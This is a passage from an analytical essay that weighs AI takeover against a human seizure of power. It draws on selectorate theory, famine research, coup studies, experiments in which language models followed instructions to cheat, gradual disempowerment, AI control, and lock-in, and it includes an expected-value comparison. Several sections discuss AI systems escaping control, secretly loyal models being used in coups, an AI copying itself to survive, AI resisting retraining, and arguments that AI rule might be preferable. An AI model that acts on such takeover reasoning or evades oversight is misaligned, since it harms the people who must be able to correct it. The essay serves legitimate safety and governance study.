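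A large selectorate also makes it easier for a ruler to keep supporters loyal, because a supporter who helps a rival into power might not get a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival needs 1,000 people and can choose them from a million party members, the supporter's chance of a place is about one in a thousand, so the present ruler can keep him loyal with a fairly small reward. If the rival has to choose from 2,000 nobles, the chance is one in two, and the ruler has to give him much more. A dictator therefore does best with a small coalition and a large selectorate.

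Bueno de Mesquita later illustrated the theory with Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once, so a difference in character can't explain why he governed them differently. In Belgium, where he needed the cooperation of an elected parliament, his governments limited child labour and gave every adult man at least one vote. In the Congo he needed only a small force of officers and soldiers, and he let them mutilate and starve people for rubber.

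One objection is that Leopold may have cared about Belgians but not about Africans. Bueno de Mesquita responds by pointing to Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese dictator who also relied on a small coalition and plundered the country. This weakens the racial explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Mobutu did nothing on the scale of the rubber terror.

The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that countries with larger coalitions did better on many measures of welfare. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the data in 2008 and argued that the method had failed to separate coalition size from other features of democracy. When they corrected this, most of the results disappeared. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors published new tests that supported their findings. However, nobody can observe the size of a coalition directly, so they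 had estimated it from information about how each country chose its leaders, which researchers also use to measure democracy. It is therefore easier to show that democracies treat their people better than to show that coalition size is the reason.

### Famines and the deaths of leaders

The best-known evidence that accountability saves lives comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who claimed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy. A famine usually threatens only a small part of the population, and a government can often prevent one by paying people for relief work so that they can buy food. A government that faces elections has a strong reason to do this, and a free press warns it early. China had neither elections of this kind nor a free press during the Great Leap Forward famine. India's last great famine killed two to three million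 people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. India has had severe droughts since independence in 1947, but no famine on that scale.

Critics have questioned whether Sen's claim holds without exception. Olivier Rubin (2009) points to deadly food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these cases refute Sen depends on how many people have to die before a crisis counts as a famine, and on how well a democracy has to work to count as a functioning one.

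Elections also seem to do much less to prevent ordinary hunger and disease. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze compared India's normal death rate with China's lower one. They calculated that the difference amounted to nearly four million extra deaths a year in India, or about as many every eight years as China's famine had caused. Voters punish a government for a visible disaster much more reliably than for a slow one. A ruler who had to win elections, whether human or AI, could still let many people suffer if the suffering didn't make news.

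In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested how much individual leaders affect a country's economic growth. A change in growth after a new leader takes over is weak evidence of a leader's effect, because a failing economy may have brought the old leader down. Jones and Olken therefore studied leaders who had died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is more or less random. They had usable data on 57 such leaders since the Second World War.

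After an autocrat died, the country's growth rate changed by more than chance would explain, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Deaths of democratic leaders had no clear effect. Across all the countries, a leader one standard deviation better than another was estimated to add about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which is a great deal over a decade. But the sample is small, and growth depends on competence as well as kindness. William Easterly and Steven Pennings later warned that growth figures are so erratic that it is very hard to tell which individual leaders helped or harmed their countries.

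If Jones and Olken are right, a democratic constitution makes it matter less who rules, as Madison and Popper hoped. But a ruler's character and ability matter more where the limits on power are weak. Evidence that outside limits restrain rulers is therefore no reason to disregard the values of a ruler who has escaped them. A person or AI system that had taken over the world would face fewer limits than any autocrat in the sample.

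### People who can refuse

Even a dictator who faces no courts or elections depends on other people. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own governments or armies removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed only 32.

Subordinates can also save lives by disobeying. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal often fails. When the Chinese leadership sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops and went to prison for it, and other commanders carried out the order. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any man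 who didn't feel able to shoot the Jews of a Polish village, but only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted straight away, according to the historian Christopher Browning.

Death also limits human rulers. In a later study, Jones and Olken compared assassinations that killed an autocrat with attempts that failed, often by luck. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one. An AI ruler could guard against assassination by making copies of itself.

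Soldiers who refuse to fire may be afraid of ending up on the losing side, but some refuse because they think it is wrong to shoot unarmed people. This suggests a better version of premise 4, that human values may have protected people more through the thousands who had to carry out the ruler's orders than through the ruler. Even Stalin had to work through people who could sympathise with his victims, and he spent a lot of effort making them too frightened to act on that sympathy, which a human or AI ruler with machines for followers wouldn't need to do.

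### Law between the strong and the weak

Robin Hanson, who prefers law to shared values, also relies on outside limits. He thinks that once robots are far more capable than people, humanity will be like a retiree choosing a country to live in. A retiree doesn't need the locals to want his labour or share his tastes, as long as prices are low and nobody steals his savings. Hanson expects the robots' economy to be so rich that humanity's savings would buy a comfortable place in it, though not a central one.

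The robots might have their own reasons to uphold property law, but they could exclude humans from its protection. The United States enforced contracts between its citizens while repeatedly breaking treaties with Native American nations.

In 1751, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought ordinary humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but the rules of justice and property wouldn't apply to them. Those rules, in his view, exist for people who are roughly equal and all gain from keeping them. If he was right, people living among much stronger robots would have to rely on the robots' compassion, so Hanson's argument would need the robots to have at least one human value.

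The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic, also doubts that property rights would protect people. In an interview with Wiblin, he pointed out that kings once owned everything and had absolute power but ended up as figureheads, and that English landowners missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He thinks people who legally owned a huge machine economy but contributed nothing to it could similarly lose control. He expects the danger to come late, when land or energy becomes scarce and the machine economy could use an acre far more productively than a family could.

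Duvenaud concedes that feeding humans would be very cheap and that he has no conclusive argument that they would lose everything. His examples of kings don't settle the matter either. The British royal family lost its power but kept its palaces, which is roughly the retirement Hanson has in mind, while revolutionaries shot the Russian royal family.

### A ruler who needs nobody

A human ruler with enough AI could escape most of the limits that held earlier rulers. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. A head of state could command a robot army loyal to him, as Davidson described in his interview. Somebody at an AI company could also secretly train a model to be loyal to them. If the company used that model to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army that bought those models would be installing systems secretly loyal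 to that person.

The report also describes how, even without hidden loyalties, a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, break into its opponents' computers and design weapons, while everyone else had only weaker systems. Today a conspirator has to recruit strategists, hackers and engineers, any of whom might reveal the plot. With millions of copies of an AI that can do those jobs, he could plan everything almost alone.

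In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition could shrink from thousands of people to a few engineers, and perhaps to none. No public good would then be worth providing for political reasons, so the ruler would provide clean water, for example, only if he wanted people to have it.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and replacing an army would take many robots as well as capable software. But a ruler would only have to replace enough soldiers to overpower those who might refuse. Governments are also likely to want military AI for ordinary reasons, such as keeping their soldiers out of danger, so much of the equipment could be in place before anybody planned to misuse it.

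### Would machines refuse?

Whether AI would remove this limit depends partly on how readily AI systems carry out wrongful orders. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared machines with people on a small scale. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning as many cents for each roll as the number they reported. Some made the reports themselves, and others left the job to a simple program, which they instructed in one of several ways.

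| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People were much more willing to cheat when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. A ruler might similarly find it easier to tell an AI system to "restore order" than to tell it whom to kill.

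In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers gave to 975 human agents and to language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the die task, the models obeyed instructions to cheat fully about 95% of the time. In a second task, which used a tax return and in which cheating took money from the Red Cross, they obeyed about 60% of the time. Human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two tasks, though the researchers paid them to comply.

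Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on most of the models in the die task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instructions. This would do little to restrain a dictator, who is unlikely to add such a ban to his own instructions.

The experiment is a weak guide to what would happen in a coup. The models are old now, only cents were at stake, and a model might reasonably treat a die roll as a game. The models refused more often in the tax task, possibly because they recognised tax evasion as wrong, so they might refuse still more often if somebody ordered a massacre. People who refuse to cheat for a stranger on the internet may also obey an officer, as most of the men in the German battalion did. But the results do show that a machine can be a worse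 safeguard than an ordinary person just by doing as it is told, even if it isn't evil.

Another problem is that copies of one AI model would tend to make the same choice. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each independently has a one-in-four chance of refusing. Almost always, between 200 and 300 will refuse. If he instead uses 1,000 copies of one AI model, and there is a one-in-four chance that the model refuses such orders, then there is a three-in-four chance that no copy refuses. Real soldiers influence each other, so their refusals aren't independent either. But a ruler could test the order on the model in a simulation first and retrain it if it refused, which is much harder to do with an army of people.

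### Losing the limits without a coup

People could also lose these protections without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

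The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed them. States built schools to get educated workers and extended political rights to get willing soldiers. If AI did most of the work, a government could tax the profits of AI's owners instead of workers' wages. It could also use AI to staff the police and draft laws. This could happen even if no leader wanted it, because a country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind one that didn't.

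The usual remedy is for governments to share out the wealth that AI produces, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could make people more dependent, because citizens would need the government's money instead of the government needing theirs, as it does today. Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He expects governments to restrict protest once large numbers of unemployed people have time to block roads every day. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing their power because they had become so good at using it, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant.

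Oil-rich countries are the closest thing to a test of how rulers behave when they depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", which found that governments funded by natural resources need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say. Norway is an exception, though it was a democracy long before it found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no sign that oil wealth makes them more authoritarian in the long run. Rich countries also spend large sums on pensioners, most of whom don't work. Pensioners and their children vote, but many people would want to look after pensioners anyway.

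So people are probably protected by more than their rulers' need for them. Nobody knows how much protection would remain without that need, because even oil states still need human soldiers and police. But if the argument is right, rule by humans could get much worse even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Teaching AI to say no

AI systems might take over the role of the soldier who refuses. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document, which it uses in training, about the values it wants its model, Claude, to have. An article in the *California Law Review*, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, quotes the document's instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if Anthropic makes the request. The document gives much the same reason as Davidson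 and his co-authors, that seizing power used to require the cooperation of many people, whom AI could replace. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly.

This makes the AI's values the safeguard again. The refusal protects people only if it is a value Claude acts on, not just one it professes. Anthropic's announcement of the constitution, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), admits that the model's behaviour might not always live up to the document. The constitution also covers only the company's main models, so it might not apply to a special model for an army. Claude would also have to recognise an illegitimate order, which could be difficult if the person giving it claimed to be putting down somebody else's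 coup.

The people who control the training could also remove the refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Claude's constitution doesn't specify who may change it or who has to approve a change. He thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because the present version surely contains mistakes. But the American constitution restrains presidents partly because they can't rewrite it by themselves.

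Letting the model resist such changes would be dangerous in a different way. Anthropic tells Claude to give human oversight priority over its own ethical judgement, mainly because the company worries that it will fail to give Claude good values. Claude may openly decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it isn't supposed to lie, sabotage work or fight attempts to retrain it. A usurper who controlled the company could therefore retrain Claude to obey him. If Claude did fight retraining, it would hinder the usurper, but it would also hinder honest engineers trying to correct a Claude with bad values.

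### Power that others can check

Some people conclude from all this that nobody, human or AI, should hold power that others can't check. They can hold this view without believing that every possible ruler is wicked, because it is hard to tell a good candidate from one who is pretending to be good, and even a good ruler makes mistakes that others must be able to correct. Popper valued democracy mainly because citizens can get rid of a government without bloodshed.

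Applying Hume's maxim to AI would mean designing safeguards on the assumption that the model is a knave. Researchers at Redwood Research have developed this approach, which they call "AI control". For example, a weaker model that people trust can check the work of a stronger, untrusted one and pass anything suspicious to a human. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the same caution to the people in charge. They want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, and armies to use AI that follows the law rather than one person's orders.

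Thomas Hobbes would have objected that divided power leads to civil war. The United States deliberately divided its government's powers and still had a civil war, but many absolute monarchies had civil wars too. A more serious worry about AI is that a company or government may get far ahead within months, before a system of checks has time to respond.

The demand for checks rules out both unchecked AI and unchecked human rule, so it doesn't settle which would be worse. It mostly applies before anyone has taken over. Once a human or AI ruler can safely ignore auditors, courts and every rival, the only remaining restraint is the ruler's own values.

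## How the worst outcomes compare: extinction, cruelty and a lost future

An unchecked ruler might kill everyone, keep people alive and make them suffer, or waste a future that could have been very good. An AI system and a human would probably tend toward different outcomes, because they would want different things.

### Whether anyone would be left

A human ruler has a reason not to kill everybody that an AI might lack. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's note argued that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people. They want others to love them, admire them or cower before them, and a ruler who has killed everyone has nobody left to do so.

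Matthew Barnett, who had doubted that newcomers with different values make everyone worse off, replied that no human has ever had this much power, so we have little evidence about what one would do with it. Past conquerors were kind to some people because they needed them. Hitler, for instance, protected his inner circle because he couldn't have governed without it. Barnett finds it fairly plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he liked better, including an AI. Barnett also expects AI companions to be funnier, braver and more attractive than human ones, so a ruler who wanted company might not choose humans.

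The other participant guessed that the need for human company goes too deep for this. That seems right about most people, but a ruler who needed company, or an audience, would need only a few thousand people and could do without the other eight billion. Human wants therefore protect fairly well against extinction but poorly against mass killing. Even the protection against extinction is imperfect because, as Davidson notes, some people may not care whether humanity dies out. A few people actively want mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, though even its leader expected some people to survive, since he preached that his followers would live through a coming world war.

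An indifferent AI wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. In another online discussion, one commenter thought that a paperclip-making AI would want to stop people from building a rival AI, but could do that by killing the few who knew how, and would gain nothing by hunting down tribes in the Amazon. Another commenter replied that the AI would plan very far ahead, that the tribes' descendants might learn to build computers, and that killing everyone could take less effort than watching them for thousands of years. Whether it would kill everyone depends on how much effort each option would take, which nobody knows. The risk of extinction still looks clearly higher under an AI that cares nothing for people than under nearly any human.

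Barnett doubted that this difference matters as much as it seems to. He thought that even if a tyrant kept a large population alive, those people would have so little power compared with the tyrant that the result wouldn't be very different morally from extinction. The other participant disagreed strongly, because survivors could one day live in a better world, while extinction would end that chance. How much the chance is worth depends on how long the tyranny would last.

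### Rule without an end

Tyrannies have ended because the tyrant died, his successors wanted something else, his officials stopped believing in him or a foreign army invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove nearly all of these causes.

A ruler who wants his wishes to outlast him has always had to write them down, and later readers interpret the words to suit themselves. With AI, he could store a system that can work out what he would have decided, even in cases he never considered. Computers can keep copies in different places, compare them and repair any that have changed. If later AI officials disagreed about what the founder intended, they could run the stored original and consult it. AI officials could also govern and police, and they wouldn't grow old or gradually lose faith in the regime. A regime that controlled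 the whole world would also have no foreign enemies.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that institutions of this kind could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this is technically possible, not that anyone will do it. A ruler would have to solve much of the alignment problem, since he couldn't preserve his goals in an AI that didn't reliably hold them. The same technology could also preserve something good, such as a ban on torture.

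An AI ruler would find all this easier than a human would. It is already a program, so it could copy and store itself, and by Bostrom's argument it would have a reason to keep its goals unchanged. A human ruler would have to decide which of his present wishes to make permanent, and he might hesitate. In the discussion of Davidson's note, one commenter thought nearly all human takeovers would be easier to recover from than most AI takeovers, since humans die and change their minds. Another questioned this, because a human who had seized power would surely ask his AI how to keep it. The first commenter accepted this, and also that AI might even make the ruler immortal, but still thought a human would be easier to influence or outlive.

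So a human takeover leaves a better chance of recovery, though the chance is smaller than history suggests. Stalin's prisoners had to wait for him to die, but prisoners of a ruler with advanced AI might be freed only if he fell before securing his position or later relented.

### Cruelty for its own sake

At first sight, an AI ruler seems less likely than a human one to make people suffer. A commenter on Davidson's note listed reasons people hurt each other, including revenge, envy, spite, religious dogma, sexual desire and the wish to keep others in their place. An AI with no interest in people would have none of these. Money and computers help with almost any goal, but making people suffer does not, so the argument for expecting AI to seek power is not a reason to expect it to be cruel. Davidson also thinks sadism and revenge are much more likely in humans, and expects developers to try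 not to reward such traits in AI.

Advanced technology would let a vengeful ruler keep an enemy alive for centuries and, if he could make conscious copies of a mind, punish a thousand copies. He needn't be a sadist, since ordinary Christians and Muslims have believed for many centuries that God justly punishes the wicked without end. A ruler who sincerely believed that some crimes deserve endless punishment could, for the first time, carry it out.

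An AI might have such motives too if it had learned them from us. GPT-4o apparently had, since training it on insecure code brought out a tendency to favor tyranny. Cruelty could also be useful to an AI that didn't enjoy it. The AI might threaten to torture people to coerce a rival that cared about them, and it might sometimes have to carry out a threat to be believed.

Indifference can cause suffering without any threats. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue that severe suffering on a cosmic scale is about as serious and as probable a risk as extinction. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed billions of digital workers might therefore build them to feel pain, if that was the most efficient way to make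 them work well. Humans have empathy partly because their ancestors needed one another. A lone superintelligence would have no such need, so it might not care what its workers felt.

Farming already causes suffering on a huge scale, though hardly anyone involved hates the animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many after miserable lives in cages or crowded sheds. Whether a digital worker could suffer is an open question. Sotala and Gloor point out that if even simple programs can suffer, an indifferent ruler would probably create a great many sufferers by accident. If a program must represent itself in a particular way to suffer, there might be far fewer.

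### Tomasik's estimates

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubted the common assumption that an AI that killed all life would at least end pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he listed possible sources of suffering under an uncontrolled AI and under one inspired by human values, and gave each a number in arbitrary units. He called the numbers made up, but his reasons for them are useful.

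An AI with any large project would run huge numbers of programs, some of which might suffer. Tomasik scores this suffering at −20 under the uncontrolled AI and −30 under the human-inspired one. Human empathy might lead to gentler programs, but human values are more varied than paperclip production and need more computing, since a happy life has to keep running while a finished paperclip needs no further computing.

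Scientific experiments get −80 under the uncontrolled AI and −60 under the human-inspired one. Either AI might simulate brains and ecosystems in detail because they are too complicated to understand otherwise, and the animals in a detailed enough simulation might feel pain. Tomasik expects human-inspired AI to be somewhat more careful, much as laboratories now try to limit the pain of the animals they use.

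Tomasik gives human-inspired AI another −100 for simulations that people would want for their own sake. Someone might play a violent game whose monsters were conscious, or simulate a party in such detail that insects being eaten by a spider on the ceiling could feel it. He doesn't think most such simulations would contain intense suffering, but he worries that there could be so many that even a small share would add up. The uncontrolled AI has no matching entry, because it isn't trying to give anybody an interesting life.

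The essay, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, leaves open which kind of AI would cause more suffering on average. That seems reasonable with numbers like these. But the estimates do separate two effects of human values that people tend to treat as one. Empathy would reduce the suffering in each mind, and the human wish for rich and varied lives would increase the number of minds that could suffer.

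### Nearly the right values

An AI with nearly human values might do more harm than one that cares only about paperclips. The paperclip AI has little reason to create people, but the other might create them in astronomical numbers, and if it had one important value wrong, they might all suffer. An essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik's website, calls this a "near miss" and warns that in some such cases, promoting your values more successfully could make the future worse by those same values.

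For instance, developers might give an AI a strong desire to keep humanity alive but no concern for whether anyone was happy. One commenter in an online discussion thought this would be much worse than extinction in a nuclear war. Another expected it to be merely bleak. That commenter argued that the most efficient way to preserve people is to keep them unconscious in sealed containers, and that the AI would have a reason not to make people miserable, since they might try to kill themselves.

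A simpler mistake has already happened on a tiny scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a small language model on people's ratings of its text. The raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. Its English stayed natural because a separate part of the training still worked. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the training had finished. The error could lead the model to write what people disliked only because the training already used their ratings.

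Reducing Suffering suggests that the danger of enormous suffering might be greatest if developers succeed in most respects at aligning an AI but fail in one. An AI built with no attempt at alignment would probably have goals unrelated to people, while a fully aligned AI would aim for what is good for them. Reducing Suffering compares this pattern to the Laffer curve in economics, in which a government collects no tax at a rate of 0%, very little at 100%, and the most somewhere in between.

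Near misses could still be very improbable. Katja Grace's point about faces applies here, since a system that learns values from millions of examples may get many details slightly wrong without losing or reversing a whole value. But the possibility of a near miss complicates one comfort that Davidson and some of his readers find in AI takeover, that a partly aligned AI would have kept some human values. Keeping some is usually better than keeping none, but not if the AI still wants to create people and has lost the values that would have made it treat them well.

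Human rulers can be near misses too. An inquisitor who burned a heretic to save souls cared about the people he was protecting, and perhaps even about the heretic, but one belief about the afterlife turned this concern into a reason for torture.

### Whether an AI's future could be a good one

An AI that took over and wiped out humanity would probably not leave the universe empty. It might spread to other stars and build a civilisation there. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether such a civilisation could be worth having. He said the question of which AIs would make good successors might be the most important in moral philosophy.

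Christiano separates the question of whether an AI has experiences that matter, so that mistreating it would be wrong, from the question of whether we should be glad for it to get what it wants. Sympathetic people often confuse the two. Parents are glad for their children to get what they want, and many people assume they would feel the same about AI. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AI to the companies people create. We might then picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. It might or might not be conscious, and it would be better than any human at looking sympathetic.

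But he also thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He counts an AI as one if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. In his deliberately far-fetched example, people simulate an Earth-like planet on a computer, wait for a civilisation to evolve there, and then give it control of the real world. Its members would never have learned to obey us, but they would have come into being in much the way we did, and Christiano sees little reason to think their lives and projects would be worth less than ours. He guessed that good outcomes of this kind might recover about 25% of the value that people would otherwise lose by building unaligned AI. He said that with more thought the figure might fall to zero or rise above 90%.

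A commenter objected that the simulated civilisation is a good successor only because its values resemble ours, which makes it aligned. The objection is correct if "aligned" means having values like ours, but Christiano used the word more narrowly, to mean doing what its makers want. Both agree that an AI might be unaligned in this narrower sense and still have good values, which is what anyone who prefers AI takeover hopes for.

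Christiano still wanted people to build aligned AI if they could, because they could then think for longer and hand over control later if that seemed wise. This is a strong argument for humanity keeping control, but a much weaker one for a human takeover, since only one person would then have that choice.

### What people would do with the stars

In 2024 Barnett argued that, for someone who cares equally about every being's welfare, it is unclear whether aligned AI would lead to a better future than unaligned AI. He argued that AI systems with dull goals might still enjoy achieving them, as people enjoy buying expensive watches, and that systems trained on human writing would probably share many human ideas about what matters. He also thinks people overestimate how good a future with aligned AI would be, because aligned AI would do what its owners wanted, and its owners would mostly want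 things for themselves.

Barnett cites 2019 figures showing that a typical American household spent about 3.1% of its money on gifts and charity and nearly all the rest on itself. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but he sees no clear sign that they are more generous. Most people eat meat, although many dislike what happens to the animals. He therefore expects that if AI systems worked better when they could suffer, people with aligned AI would probably let them suffer. A commenter thought that once everyone was enormously rich, their selfish wants would be satisfied and most resources would be left for moral projects, but Barnett doubted that such wants have a limit.

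Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Barnett that hardly any of the future's welfare will be a by-product of people's shopping, because somebody who sets out to create good lives can do it far more efficiently. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a computer devoted to creating happy lives produces 1,000 times as much welfare as one doing ordinary work. If people used only 1% of their computers that way, those computers would produce about 91% of all the welfare. On this view, the future's value depends mostly on how many people or AI systems would try to create good lives, and on how good their idea of a good life is.

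Greenblatt also thinks that a generous minority could end up with most of the universe. He imagines that 90% of people compete for status and want the best land on Earth or the prettiest stars, while the other 10% want vast amounts of computing power to create good lives. The minority could buy distant galaxies cheaply because few others would want them.

Barnett replied that happiness counts just as much when a being creates it for selfish reasons, and that AI systems might be as likely to create it as people are. Greenblatt expected thoughtful humans to reach views fairly close to his own after long reflection. He expected this much less of AI systems, because training may leave them with strange and specific wants. He roughly guessed that a future under human control would have about two-thirds of the value it would have if he controlled it himself, and a future under AI control about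 a ninth. He had almost no confidence in these numbers.

Greenblatt's argument works best if many people share control, because a generous tenth of humanity could then buy galaxies and use them well. If one man owned everything, their use would depend on him, and the chance that he belonged to the generous tenth may be well below one in ten, given how he took power. He might give away what he didn't want, but nobody could make him. So someone could agree with Greenblatt entirely and still doubt that a human takeover would be much better than an AI takeover.

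### How far a dictator's vices would reach

One commenter on Davidson's note thought this wouldn't matter much, because a dictator's worst qualities would affect only a small part of the universe. Power-hungry people can want terrible things for those around them, but few have strong wishes about other galaxies. The commenter imagined a future that was bad where the dictator could see it, somewhat better where he could send messages without a long delay, and pretty good everywhere else. Light from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to reach us, so a dictator who enjoyed watching people grovel would gain little from making people grovel there.

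This might well be true of a sadist or a glutton, but it is less likely to be true of somebody with an ideology. As another commenter pointed out, most people have opinions about how everyone ought to live, and some of these opinions are ugly. Himmler's hatred extended to people he had never met. The same commenter asked why a ruler would let free people settle the galaxies. If he wanted to live for as long as physics allowed, he could send out machines to store the universe's energy for himself. Even if he didn't want the energy, he might fear that distant settlers would come back with an army.

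An AI with unlimited wants would not confine its influence to a nearby region. An AI that wanted to make paperclips, for example, would value a paperclip in Andromeda as much as one on Earth. A human ruler with limited, personal wants might therefore do much less harm to the long-run future than such an AI, while a human ruler with a grand plan might do about as much.

### A comparison with invented numbers

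Suppose that an AI takeover has a 50% chance of causing human extinction, which counts as 0, and a 50% chance of leading to a decent future, which counts as 1. Suppose that a human takeover has a 5% chance of causing extinction, a 60% chance of leading to a decent future and a 35% chance of leading to lasting cruelty. Lasting cruelty counts as −*x*, where *x* says how much worse it is than extinction. None of these numbers is a forecast. Selection has already done its work in them, since each describes an AI or a human that has actually taken over. The average results are

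AI takeover: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Human takeover: 0.05 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.35 × *x* = 0.6 − 0.35*x*

The human is better only if 0.6 − 0.35*x* is more than 0.5, so *x* must be below about 0.29. The human is one-tenth as likely to cause extinction, but that advantage is outweighed if lasting cruelty is even moderately worse than extinction.

It is hard to judge *x* directly, but it can help to imagine choosing between painless extinction for humanity and a gamble that leads either to lasting cruelty or to a decent future. If you would take the gamble only when the chance of cruelty was below 78%, your *x* is about 0.29. If your cutoff is 50%, your *x* is 1, and if it is 9%, your *x* is about 10. Anyone with either of these lower cutoffs should prefer the AI takeover in this example.

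Other assumptions matter as well. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the example | The human takeover is better if *x* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.29 |
| AI causes extinction 80% of the time | 1.14 |
| AI causes extinction 20% of the time | never better |
| Human rule leads to cruelty 10% of the time and a decent future 85% | 3.5 |
| A decent future under AI is worth only half as much | 1.0 |
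| Human extinction counts as −1 under either ruler | 1.57 |
| An AI that kills everyone goes on to build something worth 0.25 | never better |

The second, third and fourth rows change forecasts, which better evidence could in principle settle, but no evidence about AI or dictators would settle the changes in the last three. Someone who thinks the death of everyone alive is a disaster in itself, not merely the absence of a good future, will tend to favour the row with −1. Barnett thinks extinction would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive, but not far worse than the same billions dying of old age over several decades. He regards special concern for the human species as a kind of prejudice. Many people would call it loyalty, and would see no value in an AI civilisation that replaced us.

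Someone who cares most about preventing suffering will have a very high *x* and so will prefer the AI in every row. But the example leaves out near misses. Suppose that 2% of AI takeovers end in a near miss, and that these would otherwise have led to a decent future. Someone whose *x* is 1 would then prefer the human takeover if a near miss is more than about 11.5 times as bad as a decent future is good. If an AI filled galaxies with suffering minds, the ratio could be far higher than that.
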